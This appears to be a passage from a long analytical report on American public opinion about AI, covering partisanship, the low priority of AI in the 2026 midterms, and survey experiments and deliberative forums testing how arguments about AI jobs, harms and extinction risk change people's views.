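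Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that described a congressional candidate by party and by one position on AI, both chosen at random. Supporting liability for harm to children made candidates of either party more attractive. The Republican leadership favored limits on state regulation, but Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral toward candidates who supported them, and Trump voters in several of the Republican states studied closely were put off.

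Defenders of Zaller's model can answer that many Republicans may never have heard what their leaders wanted, and that the leaders were divided anyway. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, is a Republican and one of the AI industry's harshest critics. A pollster could test the model by checking whether Republicans and Democrats differ most among people who follow AI politics closely.

In the same survey, respondents rated statements by public figures without knowing who had made them, so they can't have been deferring to the speaker. Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to cultivate moral discernment, which is hard to disagree with, won the most agreement, at 60%. Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man won 44%. A call by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to clear away red tape won 35%, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Showing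 the names to half the respondents would have let the researchers measure how much the names matter.

Taken together, the evidence suggests that party affects whom Americans trust with AI more than it affects what rules they want.

### High concern, low priority

People's opinions on an issue have little effect on politics unless they care about it more than other issues. Political scientists call this relative importance salience. Pollsters measure it by asking voters to name the most important problem facing the country, either in their own words or from a list.

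By this measure, AI was a very minor issue in the elections of November 2026. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's pre-election survey. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Butler's *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Pew found much the same in July, when most voters wanted to hear candidates talk about prices and affordability.

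Senior congressional staff had the same impression. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% included AI or data centres. Staff can misjudge voters, but a legislator whose advisers think AI won't affect how people vote has little electoral reason to take on the industry.

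These results are consistent with the polls that found widespread concern about human survival. A voter can be worried about AI and still put groceries, health insurance, a war and the state of democracy ahead of it. When a pollster accepts only one answer, an issue in fifth place looks the same as one the voter has never thought about. Someone who answers "the economy" may also be thinking of a job that AI could take.

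AI ranks higher when the question is closer to home. Toscano and Stone asked parents which things worried them about their children's future:

| Worry about their children's future | Parents |
|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 51% |
| Safety from crime | 50% |
| Quality of education | 47% |
| What AI will do to their job prospects | 38% |
| The country's political direction | 38% |
| Climate change | 21% |

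These parents could choose several worries from a list that included AI, which makes them more likely to choose it. Still, few parents had heard of the danger from AI four years earlier, and these parents chose it as often as politics and more often than the climate.

There are other signs that the gap between concern and priority is narrowing. The share of Americans who told the Rutgers researchers they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026. Large majorities of November voters opposed building data centres in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, CBS News' exit poll found that opponents of data centres voted for the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown (CBS News, 2026). This doesn't show that the issue won Brown the seat, because he also led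 among independents and people who thought the economy was in bad shape, many of whom may have disliked data centres too.

Data centres are an unusual AI issue because people can oppose one over its use of land and electricity without having any view on whether machines will escape human control. Attention to AI seems to be growing where AI affects jobs, children and neighbourhoods. There is much less sign that voters prioritise existential risk.

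### Leicht's case against seeking attention

In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a leading political issue, policy on it follows the public mood rather than the merits of the case. He thinks many campaigners for AI safety are mistaken to see the low priority of their cause as the main obstacle. They expect that once voters care enough, politicians will act and the laws will reflect what voters want.

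Leicht argues that AI's effects on society are so complex and indirect that hardly anyone can tell what it has caused, so people rely on simple stories instead. On this view, people will blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason. They will notice a closed call centre much more easily than benefits such as slightly faster growth. The dangers that worry Leicht most, including misuse in biology and cyberattacks, may give little warning before they do serious damage, so they will probably get less attention than their size warrants.

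Leicht's version closely resembles the claim that complexity makes people accept the prevailing account, but it allows for more than one account. Each political camp connects AI to a grievance it already has. Critics of capitalism see corporations out of control, while opponents of big technology firms see AI companies as the next big technology firms. In this version, how unpopular AI becomes depends on how firmly people accept these stories and how bad they feel about the economy, and only weakly on how dangerous AI is.

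Leicht's main example is Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members of Congress who took up AI safety. Leicht believes their wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, because the issue fits its existing case against corporations. Safety campaigners reached them early and influenced the language. The result was a proposal that Leicht considers incoherent and that its supporters defend mainly as a way to send a message.

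Leicht accepts that public attention is effective at stopping proposals. Country musicians, populist conservatives and people who fear extinction had little in common, but together they helped defeat the attempts to block state AI laws. But such a coalition falls apart when its members have to agree on what a law should contain. Leicht therefore advises campaigners to settle precise questions quietly, before they attract public attention, and to prepare workable proposals for issues that are bound to attract it, such as jobs.

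The party reversal supports part of Leicht's argument. Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans went from being less confident in AI than Democrats to being more confident, though nothing about AI itself can have made it safer for Republicans and more dangerous for Democrats. The prominence of data centres in the midterms also fits, since they are a local grievance and not the risk that safety researchers worry about most. However, majorities in both parties want strict regulation, which gives politicians a steadier basis for action than Leicht's account of volatility suggests.

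The most serious difficulty is that quiet bargaining also has to give companies a reason to negotiate. California's SB 1047 was a fairly precise bill, but many voters had no firm view of it, so Newsom could veto it without much fear of the electorate. Leicht anticipates this objection and calls it a rational reaction for people who want regulation. He answers that companies should compromise now because later, populist laws will be worse for them. That argument only works if companies believe the public will eventually be angry enough, so even Leicht's strategy relies on the threat that voters will come to care about the issue.

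Leicht is also troubled by the democratic objection that this keeps the public out for a while, but replies that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and let voters judge the result. Voters would then be judging a complicated law with the same limited time and reliance on party labels that they have now. Leicht also concedes that people who think disaster is both likely and close have no reason to wait. For them, an unpredictable policy may be better than a careful one that arrives too late.

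## Experiments with arguments about AI

Leicht expects simple stories to drive public opinion on AI, and many campaigners hope their warnings will. Survey experiments can test how easily either happens. Researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the texts. People who change their answers after reading only one side have been persuaded, but they may not have examined the argument. They are more likely to have weighed the arguments if they change their answers after hearing both sides, although they may still have followed whichever speaker they liked.

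### A politician's statement about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. To test respondents' knowledge, the researchers first asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work through prediction techniques, a predefined set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. They picked one knowledge question at random for each person and paid 50 cents if the answer was correct. Only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Many people therefore misunderstood how chatbots work, and the chance of a payment makes it less likely that they weren't trying.

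The team then randomly assigned people to read one of three short statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician expected fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

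Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The table shows how far each statement changed that share, in percentage points:

| Statement | All three countries | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |

The 6.7-point rise means the pessimistic statement changed the answer of roughly one reader in 15. The 2.6-point fall is less certain, because it is statistically significant only after the researchers adjust for age, occupation and other characteristics. None of the three effects in Germany is clearly different from zero.

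Readers seem to have reacted more to a statement's mood than to its proposals. The optimistic politician promised government action to promote AI, yet readers became less keen on intervention, presumably because they took "intervene" to mean "restrain". The statements also had little influence on which policies people preferred. Support for redistribution rose by a similar amount after all three, including the optimistic one. The exception was a tax on robots, which had clearly more support among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one.

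People also repeated what they had just read, as Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers predicts. When asked for reasons for or against intervention, readers of the pessimistic statement were 12.1 percentage points more likely than the control group to mention job losses, and readers of the optimistic statement were 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market reason.

The statements had the most effect on people who initially disagreed with them. Before the experiment, respondents had described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs, and a language model sorted their answers into optimistic, balanced, pessimistic and "don't know". The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. This could be a sign of gullibility, but sensible people would also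 respond this way, because they learn more from an argument they haven't considered than from one they already accept. The politician also had no party, so nobody could reject the message out of party loyalty, as people do in Zaller's model.

The effects roughly doubled when Battiston and colleagues left out people who had made three or more mistakes on the questions about the statement. Part of this increase is to be expected, since careless readers will have taken in less of the statement. But the remaining readers may also differ from the control group, which had no statement to answer questions about and so could not be screened in the same way.

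Persuading people to want a policy did not make them more willing to act on it. Almost 43% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% of the sample signed when they received a link at the end of the survey. Just over half of those who signed chose a balanced petition, 36% a pessimistic one and 12% an optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign any petition, and the pessimistic statement made no clear difference. The team could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so these effects apply only to people's intentions to sign.

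Most people also expected the optimistic petition to attract the fewest signatures, even those who had chosen it. Battiston and colleagues think this expectation may have discouraged optimists from signing, which resembles Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence.

About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. Whether this shows that the effects had vanished depends on how small a difference the survey could detect. If people in every group were equally likely to return, about 694 had read the pessimistic statement and 865 had read none. The standard error of the difference between them is then:

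√(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/694 + 1/865)) ≈ 0.024

A difference has to be about 5 points to stand out from chance. The survey would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but it could easily have missed an effect of 3 points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have made people forget the paragraphs about robots.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians had little to gain from talking about AI, because doing so mobilised nobody and moved people towards the middle. That was a reasonable interpretation in 2024, but a statement from an invented politician is a weak test of what happens when the president and the opposition argue about AI for months.

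### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics say that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from harm it is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. This would be a serious problem if people simply adopted the account they had heard most recently. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people from an online panel. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

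One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

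The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale of whether AI could cause existential harms, ratings were 0.28 points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
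|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood in the next ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual significance threshold three or four would pass by chance alone.

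Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a fall that large. The fall was probably due to chance, although the second experiment also differed from the third in that half its participants were British and each person rated one statement per category instead of all of them.

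In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. When announcing the study, Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises that phrase but accepts the finding. The post argues that if Hoes was biased, it was against people who warn of extinction, so bias can't explain a result in their favour.

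The experiments measured worry, and people can become more worried about one danger without worrying less about another. But a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose which danger to address. The results therefore don't rule out the criticism that extinction takes up politicians' time or researchers' funding. The study also had no follow-up survey, so how long the extra worry lasted is unknown.

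People thought existential harms less likely than present ones, but expected about the same impact from both if they occurred. This is hard to make sense of, because taken literally it means that human extinction would have about the same impact as biased software. Some people may have given both a high number because the scale stopped at 10, and others may have found extinction too unreal to judge. Either way, a reader can become more worried about extinction without having thought much about what it would mean.

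### Human-like words and alarming content

Critics often object to phrases such as "the model thinks" or "the AI decided" because they might lead readers to overestimate the technology. If people accepted accounts of AI without scrutiny, such wording should influence them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of published articles about it. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions. Where one stated that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other stated that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Half the articles were about language models and half were about the systems that recommend films and products.

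The 718 people who read these neutral articles and passed a reading test answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies and compared the human-like and plain versions on 13 measures. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. A few pages of human-like wording made very little difference, though the researchers acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of reading.

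Another 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and became less confident that testing can make AI safe.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, but the Bayes factor for that was only 2.7, which is weak evidence.

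The result on safety testing is less certain than it looks. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If people tend to answer the later questions more doubtfully, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever they had read. The researchers judged the Doomsday packet only by the change in its own readers, but they could check for this problem by comparing those readers with the 718, who answered the same questions. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, which avoids this problem, though people who have just read several pages of warnings may guess what the researchers expect.

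Surprisingly, the packet had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI. With 97 readers, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The warnings may also have given people a worse impression of AI in general without convincing them of this specific danger. That would be a sign of weak scrutiny, since readers who had followed the argument should have changed their minds about its conclusion.

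### The warning that came last

Changing someone's opinion of AI is easier than getting them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

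Arguments about jobs ranked first, closely followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most age groups and other subgroups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call everything important. But it can't measure whether a message works at all, since one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. The test also didn't measure opinions before and after, and nobody had to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues' petitions suggest that few of those who chose a message would have acted on it.

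Because each theme had only three messages, one clumsy sentence can also lower a theme's score. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" did much worse than the other two. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations such as the Seismic Foundation and want the public to demand stricter rules on AI. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail. But they had already concluded from their own polling that jobs and relationships were better themes, and describe the test as validation.

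They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also suggest that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with the message. The experiments with headlines and with the Doomsday packet count against such a strong claim, since some views of AI became more negative within minutes. Opinion has also changed, and by September 2026 most Americans told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned about human survival.

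That doesn't refute the ranking, because people can fear for humanity and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children's school. Very few voters treated AI as a priority in November 2026. The explanation based on personal experience could even account for the rise in concern, since news of AI systems misbehaving gives people something concrete to imagine. Repeating the test now would show whether existential risk still comes last.

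Trippenbach and colleagues take much the same view of the public as the common explanation. They quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that many people "believe what their friends believe, or what has good epistemic vibes". They therefore advise campaigners to reach people through worries about jobs and children, and to use the attention to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. If this works, many supporters will back those rules for reasons that have little to do with why the campaigners want them. Such support may not last once a law is being drafted, as Leicht warned about coalitions in general. The focus groups in the message test give another reason for caution, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility, not as something to take up with a politician.

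### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

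*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports on 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people didn't change their answer. Of the other 35, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

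How far people moved depended on how much they said they had already known about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all about the arguments before.

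This pattern could mean that newcomers were easy to persuade and experts recognized the flaws in the case. It could also mean that the case was sound, and that experts had already taken it into account while newcomers were hearing it for the first time. However, all the groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the experts had not started out more alarmed than anyone else.

The experts' result depends on very few people. The 20% who moved down were two individuals. If experts were exactly as likely to move up as people with a great deal of familiarity (22%), the chance that none of ten would do so is:

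(1 − 0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

That is about one in 12, so the two groups may not really differ. "Expert" was also people's own description of themselves.

Another difficulty is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might conclude they had known little before, while someone who learned nothing new might conclude they had known a lot. These judgments could partly explain the link between inexperience and persuasion. Asking beforehand would have prevented this.

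The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group. People who had just heard Soares speak may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares, who co-wrote the book and gave the talk, also analysed the results with Kestin. They acknowledge most of these limits, including the self-selected audience and the possible social pressure.

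Kestin and Soares's survey ended with the event, so it can't show whether people still held their new estimates a week later. Newcomers left more worried and more confident, with confidence rising by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this rise as greater clarity. But the newcomers had spent an hour on a question that divides specialists, so it could equally reflect an illusion of understanding. Asking them to explain the argument in their own words would have helped to distinguish between the two.

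### A weekend with both sides

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, runs events called Deliberative Polls. Participants answer a survey, receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. These events are the closest researchers have come to observing what people think about AI after examining it.

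In October 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held the largest deliberative forum on AI with detailed results. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing online how chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys as the participants but did not join the discussions.

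The results on personal data show people distinguishing between similar proposals. Participants rated whether chatbots should use someone's past conversations to improve their experience. The table shows how much their average ratings changed, on a ten-point scale, after subtracting the change in the control group:

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
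|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user isn't informed | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| If the user is informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.99 | +0.51 |

Participants became less willing to allow secret use of personal data and more willing to allow use that people can control. If they had just become keener on AI, or warier of it, all three ratings should have moved in the same direction. Both changes were statistically significant in three of the four countries. In Germany, none of the three ratings changed significantly.

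Most other opinions did not change measurably. Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Only four of the 30 were in the United States. Chang and colleagues point out that it is also useful to know which opinions stay the same after a weekend of counterarguments. That is fair, but opinions could also stay the same because participants weren't listening.

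The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. The rises in Brazil and Germany were similar to the American one. The share who agreed that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data also rose in every country, by over 11 points in Spain and the United States. These results are hard to explain as acceptance of a one-sided story, because participants came to like AI more while learning about one of its faults.

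The discussion may not explain all of that change, since the comparison with the control group covers the proposals but not this general question. Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points in each country, so some people may have become more positive about AI because they tried it. Participants didn't learn much about how it works. The share who knew what kind of data language models train on rose by 4 to 14 points, but reached only 41% even in the best-informed country.

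The control group is also an imperfect comparison, because people willing to give up a weekend may be more open to argument than people who fill in a survey. The organisers assigned people interested in the event either to take part or to answer surveys only. About 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The pollster weighted the results by age, gender and education, but this doesn't correct for a difference in openness to argument.

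Meta also helped decide what people discussed. The proposals covered topics such as privacy, offensive jokes and romantic relationships with chatbots, but not whether companies should build more powerful systems at all. The forum therefore can't show how balanced discussion would affect views on existential risk. Participants could conclude that a well-designed chatbot is good without hearing the argument that its successors might be dangerous.

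Later forums have mostly covered similar topics. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers a forum where nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Another 1,033 people formed a control group. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies supported a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language. Because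 the sponsors sell the product, it matters that academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado one had 67. Groups of this size can reveal only large differences. In a simple comparison of two percentages near 50%, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the national groups and 18 for the Colorado ones, though surveying the same people twice reduces it somewhat.

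A written briefing inside a survey, like the one from the Program for Public Consultation, costs far less than a forum, but respondents read it alone and could not question an expert. In a discussion, people hear one another's reasons as well as their conclusions, which should make a mistaken information cascade less likely to last.

Participants in the 2023 forum were surveyed again after the weekend, but not later. Research on other subjects shows that deliberation can have effects that last long enough to matter in an election. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin draws on a large deliberation experiment with a follow-up a year later, at the American midterm elections, to examine whether people's considered opinions influenced their votes. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI. The longest follow-up among these studies of AI is Battiston and colleagues' two months, and it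 tested the effect of a few paragraphs rather than a weekend of deliberation.

### Good arguments and bad ones

To find out whether people scrutinise arguments about AI, researchers would have to give some of them a good argument and others a bad one. Petty and Cacioppo did this in 1981 with arguments about a university exam. The experiments on AI instead varied whether a text was hopeful or gloomy, which danger it described, or how human it made AI sound. The readers who moved towards the pessimistic politician might have done so just as readily if the reasoning had been bad.

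The designs also removed much of what people normally use to judge a speaker. The politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had no name, party or record, and Hoes and Gilardi gave every headline the same newspaper style. These choices made sense for isolating the effect of the message, but readers who would have distrusted a statement from a chip maker or a campaign group had no chance to do so. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a real statement from such a source.

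A better test could give some readers a sound version of a pessimistic statement and others a flawed version, such as one that cites job losses in a single factory as proof that jobs will disappear everywhere. Researchers could tell half the readers of each version that the speaker's earlier predictions had failed. If the sound version raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and the flawed version by half as much, they would need about 3,200 people for each version, or 6,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Battiston and colleagues recruited almost twice that number, so a test of this size is feasible.
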